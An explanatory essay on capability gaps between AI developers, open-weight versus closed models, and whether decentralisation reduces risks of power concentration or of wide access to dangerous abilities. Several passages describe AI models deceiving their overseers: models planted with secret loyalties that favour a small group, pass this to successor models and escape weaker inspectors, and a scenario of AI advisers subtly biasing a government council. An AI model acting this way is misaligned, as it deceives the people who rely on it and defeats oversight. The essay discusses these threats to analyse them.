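# The capability gap between AI developers as a source of risk, and what decentralisation does to it

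## What a capability gap is, and what it means to decentralise AI

Some companies and states have stronger AI models than others, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether that difference is itself a danger. A developer far ahead of the rest may be able to do things that no rival can match and no government can stop. If many developers have equally strong AI, they can hold each other in check, but they all, and perhaps all their customers, then have whatever dangerous abilities the models bring. People often propose decentralisation, meaning any change that spreads the building, supply or control of AI over more actors, as a way to keep one developer from getting far ahead. Whether it helps depends on what it spreads and to whom. The argument is also hard to follow because people use both "gap" and "decentralisation" for several different things.

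### Points and months

A capability gap is the difference between what two developers' or states' best models can do at the same time. Evaluators usually measure it in points, by giving both models the same tests and subtracting one score from the other. The lag is the gap measured in time, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates both the gap and the lag from an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. It compares the best model overall with the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The gap is the difference between their scores on each day, averaged across days. The lag is the time since the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better than today's best open-weight model.

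*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the gap on a single day in both points and days. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 368 on an index built for comparisons over time, 31 points more than the 337 scored by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's lag was 93 days, the time since an earlier Anthropic model had reached its level. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi on 4 November. A lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops, so a single reading can mislead by a month or more.

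The two units can also move in opposite directions. Here is an invented leader whose pace changes from year to year, with a follower behind it:

| Date | Leader's pace over the past year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 1 point a month | 100 | 94 | 6 points | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 4 points a month | 148 | 136 | 12 points | 3 months |
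| January, year 3 | ½ point a month | 154 | 150 | 4 points | 8 months |

The gap in points equals the lag in time multiplied by the leader's average pace over that time. During the fast year, the follower halves its lag but still ends up twice as far behind in points. When the leader slows down, the gap shrinks to a third of its size even though the lag more than doubles.

Rates of progress differ enough in practice for this to matter. On Epoch AI's index, the best score among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A six-month lag therefore amounts to seven points at the faster rate and three at the slower. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched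 a score that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 still scored nine points less than the leading model at the time, 51 against 60.

Which unit to use depends on the worry. Points are a better measure of what a leader can do today that nobody else can, while months better measure how long everyone else has to prepare. This is why AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders. But defenders need to know how long it will take followers to match what the leader has now, and the usual lag measures how long ago the leader had what followers have now. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which crossed the same threshold 4.3 months later. That figure can describe either the forward-looking lag in September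 or the backward-looking lag when R1 arrived, but nobody could have known it in September.

A gap measured in points depends on the test. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on 23 October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi now had 46 points and Claude 58, so the gap had grown from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. The wider gap is probably the better guide to difficult, unfamiliar work, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open-weight models tune harder to public tests. The gap also varies within the new index. Kimi had the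 highest score of any model on one of the coding tests, but only about half the leader's score on a test of scientific research tasks.

### Between developers, between states, and inside one company

Company rankings measure the gap between developers. The gap between states is the gap between the best models that developers on each state's territory have. The United States could therefore be well ahead of China while most American companies trail the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time) since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models some months behind. This finding is about where the leading companies are, and it doesn't imply that either government can use its country's models as it likes.

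The gap between closed and open-weight models differs from the gap between America and China, although discussions of the race between the two countries often conflate them. The two gaps overlap because the leading American developers mostly keep their models closed and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But Amazon publishes open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Among open-weight models, China is ahead. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon Ergo, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months.

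The hardest gap to see is between a company's released and unreleased models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, so for some time two companies and one government knew of a capability that outsiders could not have found in any ranking.

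*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, calls this the "model access gap" and lists five possible causes. A company may never release its best model, or may use it internally for months before release. It may sell the model with safeguards, such as refusals, that don't apply to its own staff. Prices or usage limits may keep outsiders from running the model at the scale insiders do. Insiders may also be able to train the model further for their own tasks when customers cannot. The author guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that the same delay will matter more if AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, because each month will then contain more progress.

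Almost every published measurement covers only the public frontier, meaning released models. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that private models may have reached a given score earlier. If the leaders hold back more than the followers do, the true gap is wider than the published one. According to the cryptography statement, two leading companies independently reached findings of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in this field.

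### Building, supply and control

"Decentralised" is as vague a word as "gap". The researcher Richard Ngo proposed sorting possible futures by whether the rapid advance of AI happens within one organisation in one country or across many. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a forum post written in reply, objects that this scale combines three questions whose answers can vary independently. The first is how many organisations build the most advanced models. The second is how many firms supply AI services, by running models on their own machines and selling access. The third is who controls the systems, meaning who decides what tasks they perform.

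Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates this, because only one of the three changed. In late October customers could reach it only through Moonshot's own service. On 4 November the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which made the model available for independent deployment, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). One company had still built it, but any firm with the right machines could now supply it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, put the file at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which all but rules out running it on a single consumer graphics card. Publishing the weights therefore spread supply to companies with data centres, but individuals still could not run the full model on a laptop.

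Many people can share control of an AI system even when one firm supplies it. Barnett counts it as decentralised control when millions of people set tasks for one company's chatbot. That seems a little generous, because the company still decides which requests the model refuses, and it can watch for misuse and close accounts.

Conversely, many companies could build strong models while one authority controlled them all. Barnett pictures fully centralised control as a world in which every major AI system obeys the president of the United States, but different companies could have built those systems.

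Barnett concludes from this that one common fear about AI presupposes concentrated control. The fear is that all the world's powerful AI systems might come to act as a single agent with goals that people did not intend, and seize power. He argues that having only a handful of developers would not be enough to bring this about, as long as a great many users direct the systems to different ends. The argument has a gap, because copies of one model share the faults of its training. Millions of users with different tasks could still rely on systems that fail in the same way at the same time. The number of organisations that build the models therefore matters even where control is widely spread.

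### Open weights, closed models, compute and distillation

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though some developers attach a licence that restricts use. Users can adapt such a model to their needs and strip out its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The developer cannot recover the files after release, which is why AISI describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as irreversible.

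A closed model stays on machines its developer controls or approves, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful tasks, monitor its use, and ban users. It can also change these safeguards later or withdraw the model.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It is expensive, and having more of it is one of the main advantages a leader can have, but it does not determine how developers rank. Epoch AI's estimates, one of which is speculative, suggest that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

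Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, so competitors can copy some of a closed model's ability through the interface that paying customers use.

### The leading developers in December 2026

The public frontier is "largely a contest among just three companies", the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was behind it with 60, according to the ranking published with *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

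The ranking of models depends on the measure used. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google held the top three places on Arena in mid-November and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. Arena users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, so its ranking measures what people like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do.

Meta in the United States and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China are behind the three, though Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena, ahead of every model from Anthropic and OpenAI. The highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. The Chinese developers also differ from one another in capability. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the strongest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai both scored 32, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

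Chinese companies do lead in open-weight AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, and Chinese firms including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek hold most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen series alone. AI development is also far more dispersed in China than in America. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm and a maker of phones and household goods.

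### Three positions

Three companies lead the field, and a larger group follows, much of which gives its models away. There are three main views about where the danger lies. One is that a wide gap is the main danger, because nobody can restrain a developer or state that is far enough ahead. Another is that wide access is worse, because it gives dangerous abilities to everyone, including people whom no safeguard will then stop. The third is that a careful leader needs a lead, because a developer with rivals close behind cannot slow down to make its systems safe without losing its place to someone less careful.

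## The case that a wide gap is the main danger

People who hold the first of these views worry less about what AI might do on its own than about what its owners could do with it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI can replace the people whose cooperation rulers and companies now need.
2. Whoever has far better AI than anyone else can therefore act without other people's consent.
3. Rivals with comparable AI are the main check that remains, and a wide capability gap removes it.
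4. The power that results could be permanent.

*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest defence of these steps. It points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Employees can refuse, strike or resign, so their leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. A company that ran mostly on AI would have far fewer people to persuade. Governments depend on people too, partly because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue, governments would lose that reason to look after everyone else.

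How soon AI could replace so many people is uncertain. In a survey that the profile cites, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance of all occupations being automated by 2116. The two questions are so similar that answers this far apart are a weak guide to dates. But the argument depends only on enough automation to make refusal ineffective, not on full automation.

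The first developer to automate AI research might widen its capability lead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Competitors could then accelerate too, so 80,000 Hours expects a lasting advantage only if the leader starts far enough ahead or makes a big enough first jump. Whether a lead of months would be enough is disputed.

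AI could make a concentration of power permanent. People have got rid of past rulers by striking, by rebelling or by waiting for them to die. Strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did the work and the fighting, and a government run by AI could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after his death. If one power dominated the world, no foreign rival could bring it down either. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, count a concentration of power as extreme only if it severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

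### How a lead could become unchecked power

A company with a large enough lead in cyberattack could try to take over a state by hacking its military AI, then either using it to stage a coup or shutting it down. 80,000 Hours also considers a scenario it calls "even more sci-fi", in which a company is so far ahead that it could outwit everyone or secretly build an army. Gaining power through wealth would be slower. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might earn trillions of dollars a year, and if it kept growing faster than the rest of the world, it would eventually own nearly everything. The monopoly would have to last as long as the growth did, which seems unlikely given that Epoch AI and others measure lags in months.

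A government could use AI against its own institutions. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, presumably in part because so many people would have to go along with one. If a military trained its AI systems to obey the head of state and not the law, the head of state would no longer need those people. Less drastic versions already exist. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said that the Russian authorities sometimes let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterwards with cameras and facial recognition, and come to their homes days or months later.

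Someone inside a developer could also give its models a secret loyalty to one person or a small group. Such a model would behave as intended in ordinary use but favour that person or group when it mattered. If it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and those models might end up running parts of the government and the army. Testing might not catch this, particularly if the inspectors had much weaker AI than the people who had planted the loyalty.

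Finally, one state could dominate the others. Stead and Hobbs describe a lead in military and intelligence AI large enough to neutralise an adversary's deterrent. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares countries without advanced AI to those outside Europe in the nineteenth century that faced industrialised opponents but had no industry of their own.

80,000 Hours combines several of these routes in an invented scenario. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, do the same within months. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block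 a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, that would control 60% of the compute for American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it, so he drops the idea. Those models all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but the models available to outsiders are too weak to detect the bias. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to because its decisions already go their way.

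Apex never gets far ahead of its competitors by its own efforts. It starts with a lead of months, then the government puts Apex and its American rivals into one project, and the president gives up trying to block its merger with Paradox. The gap that protects the executives is the one between the council's models and those the public can use. The scenario is therefore a better argument against putting all AI development under one authority than against one developer getting far ahead of the others.

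### The One Ring

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that a leading developer's good intentions would not be much protection. It compares a single AI project that gets far ahead of the world to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts those who try to use it for good.

He argues that power corrupts people and organisations by removing their need for others. Most want some good things and some selfish ones, and other people reward them for acting on the good ones. Because others can partly see through faked decency, it is often easier to become somewhat decent than to pretend. Someone with enough power no longer gains by pleasing people or suffers by offending them. Subordinates stop bringing bad news, so the leader's picture of the world gets worse. An organisation that expects great power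 also attracts people who want it, and those most willing to do wrong to get it have an advantage.

One possible reply is that past autocrats repressed people largely because they feared losing their position, so a ruler with nothing to fear might be kinder. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but does not find it very convincing, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would at least no longer have to do wrong to get more. Past cases cannot settle the matter, since no ruler has ever been that secure. But the reply addresses only cruelty, and a secure ruler could be kind and still have no reason to listen to anyone. Everyone else would live well only for as long as he chose. Cotton-Barratt objects to that dependence in itself, much as one can object to slavery under a kind master.

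He thinks "Three Rings" would remove quite a lot of the danger. Several projects would have to compete for customers, and the good AI they sold would make those customers harder to coerce. Customers could then demand evidence that a model had no secret loyalties, and if one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. However, he wrote the essay as a deliberately one-sided account, and he allows that a single project may still be the best option available.

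### Who holds the view, and what they propose

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist, investor and novelist, writes that "concentration of power is the greatest risk." His remedy, which he calls plural AI, starts with competition between several developers of closed models, which he considers far less risky than one dominant laboratory. He would add open-weight models and have developers use their AI systems to check one another's. He thinks competition between developers can last because customers can switch models very easily, whereas an operating system locks them in.

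In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam contrasts a plural future with a "Singleton", a single extremely powerful AI built by whichever trustworthy people got there first, and argues that history favours only the plural future. The real choice is less stark, because three companies already share the lead and most people who want tighter control over AI are not asking for a Singleton. Naam says he would change his mind if he had good reason to believe that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. His preference for plural AI therefore depends on his judgement of how dangerous individual models are.

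In July 2026, Begeek's *Pourquoi l'IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* paraphrased Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as warning that there will be a problem if AI becomes the playground of four or five giants. Those giants could be level with one another, so his worry is the gap between them and everyone else. His remedy is open-source AI, which is also his company's business.

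Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the case for open-source AI to a United Nations audience in New York in June 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported on the speech in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* and summed up the problem as proprietary AI being too expensive and too centrally controlled for most countries and companies to rely on. This is a worry about dependence, and a country that rents all its AI from abroad is exposed to its suppliers' decisions however many suppliers there are.

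Buterin's remedy is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, along with tools that keep humans working closely with AI. In the 2024 interview he also described a world with an AI for every country, and perhaps for every company and individual, so that no single actor could take over. He said this is healthier than one central AI by any ordinary political theory, but he doubted that it would be stable. If every AI improves at the same exponential rate, their relative strengths stay the same. If progress is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps growing, and power tends to concentrate in one AI unless something counteracts this.

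In November 2026 Buterin applied the argument to safety-minded companies. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that if the world cannot agree on a pause, these companies should get as far ahead as possible and then spend their lead on safety research. Buterin replies that in practice this is the same as a nationalist drive for dominance, because both tell the good side to build dangerous AI before the bad side does. He claims only medium confidence in this, and the comparison leaves out the pause that Alexander's plan requires at the end. But it does show that both plans require everyone else to trust the leader's intentions.

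### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One dispute over who controls a leading model has reached the courts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

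*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains an appeals court ruling that upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

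Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about how AI could concentrate power. It shows that a government and a developer can both claim the final say over what a leading model does, and that the government has strong legal powers to use against the developer. It also shows that the courts still function, as judges have ruled for each side.

The Anthropic case is poor evidence about capability gaps, because OpenAI and Google were close behind. Those rivals probably weakened Anthropic's position, since a government that can buy comparable models elsewhere loses little by punishing one supplier. A company far ahead of the field might have got its conditions accepted, or might have tempted the government to take it over. Rivalry between developers limits both what any of them can impose on a state and how well any of them can restrain one.

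### How experts rank the danger

Calling concentrated power the *main* danger means comparing it with other dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to make that comparison. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

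| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies took no new measures. Power centralisation ranked fourth at 18% (95% interval about 12% to 25%), but the margin was too small to be meaningful. With pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, its figure fell to 11%, still one of the five highest. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

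The experts rated concentrated power among the leading dangers, but not clearly above the others. They rated competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or states racing one another release unsafe systems, just as severe, and that risk could get worse if more developers had similar capabilities. The concentrated power category was also much wider than a gap between developers. It covered any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, including an unfair distribution of the benefits, so someone worried mainly about inequality would also have given it a high score.

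The percentages deserve caution. Experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than good forecasters do.

### Whether the gap does the damage

Power could become very concentrated even with no gap between developers. If ten companies had equally good AI and all of them replaced their staff with it, workers would lose their leverage just as they would if one company had done so. Stead and Hobbs list uneven access to the best models as only one of three ways in which AI can empower a few. The second is uneven access to hardware. By their figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC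 makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The third is an advantage from combining AI with something else, such as a police force. Neither of the last two depends on one developer having a better model than another.

How much a narrow gap would help varies with the route to power:

| Route | Would equally strong developers prevent it? |
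|---|---|
| A company hacks or outgrows a state | Largely, because rivals could find the same weaknesses and compete away the profits |
| A government turns AI on its own citizens | Hardly, because it could buy from whichever developer was willing |
| Someone plants secret loyalties in a model | Partly, if rivals had access to the model and could test it |
| One state dominates the others | Only if the equal developers were in different states |

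The bottom row is relevant now because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough to compete hard, but all three are American, so their rivalry does not help a country that fears American dominance. The second row covers probably the most familiar kind of tyranny, where the important gap is between the state and its citizens. The case for treating a gap between developers as the main danger is therefore strongest for a takeover by a company, and it gets weaker the more one worries about governments.

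### Whether equals would check one another

Even where equality could help, rivals would have to notice an abuse of power, want to stop it and be able to. Commercial competitors have a motive to expose one another, but a few large companies can also agree to share a market, and Cotton-Barratt admits that collusion could turn three rings back into one. Leading developers can coordinate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over the weaknesses in cryptography. That was probably responsible, but companies could use the same private channels to agree on something worse.

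More developers would make a secret agreement harder to keep, which favours Naam's mixture of several closed laboratories and many open-weight models over a group of three. It is unclear whether open-weight models would be strong enough to detect a hidden loyalty or repel an attack by the leader's best model, even one it had never released.

A leading AI developer faces other checks besides its rivals. It still needs staff, chips, electricity and permission to operate, and the people who hold power today have strong reasons to resist losing it. 80,000 Hours adds that would-be dictators may hesitate to use AI they cannot trust, in case it turns on them. These checks could fail if AI improved fast enough, but as long as they work, others can still constrain a developer that is well ahead.

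Attempts to strengthen the checks can also reduce one danger while increasing another. If everyone comes to believe a rival is about to seize power, some may try to seize it first. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a company to take over the state, but easier for officials to use the company's models to seize power themselves.

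## The case that wide access is the main danger

People who worry about wide access see each rival developer as an added risk, whereas people who worry about a wide gap see rivals as a safeguard. If a model could help a few people kill millions, the danger would depend on the least careful or most malicious person who had it. One attack would be enough, so everyone else's good behaviour would not help much, and each new holder would raise the odds that someone was willing to carry one out.

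### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies this reasoning to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner might want to do it but lacks the skill. A model that could guide an untrained person through weeks of work and correct their mistakes would give the loner the biologist's ability.

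Amodei argues that much of the necessary know-how was never online, contrary to sceptics who used to say that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. He adds that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He takes more seriously the objection that violent people may not want to use such weapons, since most are unsuited to months of patient work and a disease could infect them too. He still considers this weak protection, because it would take only one attack and some terrorists are patient.

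The measurements are Anthropic's own, and the company sells closed models, so it would gain from limits on open-weight competitors. Later in the essay, Amodei also writes that people should worry about AI being used to seize power, and "likely substantially more so" than about this danger.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general argument is older than current AI models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

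Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or got rid of the materials, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

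The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
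- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He uses "devastation" to mean at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

A technology can meet this standard and still be hard to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. An AI model could therefore be a black ball even if only a small, determined group could do much harm with it.

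Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so devastating civilisation might take one attacker or thousands. Halving their number would prevent disaster only if the number needed happened to lie between the new total and the old one. The general solution he finds is policing that can intercept almost anyone, along with global governance strong enough to make every country take part. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that it could also make tyranny permanent, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth it.

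Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The hypothesis also covers dangers that don't depend on wide access. In one of them, whichever state uses a weapon first gains an advantage, so two states could destroy civilisation even if nobody else had the weapon.

### Counting the holders

A short calculation shows why the number of holders might matter. Suppose that each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 1% a year, the results are:

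| Holders | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

Very small probabilities add up in the same way. A million holders, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance, would produce a risk of about 63% per year. This is why publishing a model's weights worries people more than the arrival of a sixth or seventh developer.

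The formula leaves out a good deal, including the differences between real holders. If four careful holders each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a careless one has a yearly risk of 5%, their combined risk is 5.4% a year. Without the careless holder it would be 0.4%, but without one of the careful ones it would still be 5.3%. Each new holder raises the total, but who the holders are can matter far more than how many there are.

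The formula also assumes that holders have no effect on one another. But they can deter attacks, sell defensive tools and find each other's mistakes, all of which lower *p*. If a sixth holder joined five who each had a 1% risk, the total risk would fall only if each holder's risk, including the newcomer's, dropped below about 0.83%. A new developer might lower everyone's risk that much by helping to secure the world's software, but an anonymous person who downloaded a model would not.

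The calculation makes a single holder look safest because it assigns a monopolist the same 1% as everyone else. Someone who thinks unchecked power corrupts would expect a monopolist's *p* to be much higher. Much of the disagreement between the first two views is about this assumption.

Finally, the holders may not be independent, since copies of one model share its flaws. There would then be fewer separate accidents than the formula predicts, but each could be much larger.

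### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning holders can cause harm too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but estimates its value with some random error. A harmful action will therefore go ahead if even one member overestimates its value by enough.

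The mathematics is the same as before, but *p* is now the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. Suppose the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation). One member acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. It rises because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody's judgement gets worse. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner who thought a few would do little harm released them, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

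Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one example, each of four members should act only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral.

They also raise an objection to their own principle. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed it, he probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, since most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that the curse can be real even if people in the past were too deferential, and that this bias may have gone now that scientists win prizes for originality.

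A developer thinking of publishing a model's weights is in a similar position. If several others have equally strong models and have all kept them closed, that is weak evidence that the developer has underestimated the danger. It is weak because developers don't decide purely for the common good. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to conclude that publishing weights is dangerous, and a challenger trying to win users has a reason to conclude that it is safe.

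### Why a release cannot be undone

The curse is worse when nobody can reverse the action, and publishing weights is such a case. AISI points out that copies can end up on private systems beyond any monitoring. The main safeguards change as follows:

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The developer can keep improving it | Users can often remove it easily |
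| Monitoring and filtering | Covers everyone who uses the service | Only where a hosting company chooses to add it |
| Banning users | Possible | Impossible for people who run their own copy |
| Fixing a newly found weakness | One update protects every user | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

After a model's weights are released, a company that hosts the model can add filters, a sharing site can stop offering the files, and the developer can keep its next model closed. None of this affects the copies that people already have. A developer that keeps its model closed can't take back answers the model has already given, but it can stop providing more.

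Publishing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can release the withheld model a month later, having lost a month's benefits, but cannot take back a published one.

The danger from a permanent release need not last, however. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. If defenders repair the software flaws that a model can exploit, old copies of the model can do much less harm. Vaccines and air filtration take longer to reach everyone than software fixes, so irreversibility matters most in biology.

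### What the evaluators found

Government evaluators have tested the safeguards of three leading Chinese open-weight models. AISI found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results when it tested another model, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks with no stated malicious purpose that involved developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than the American ones.

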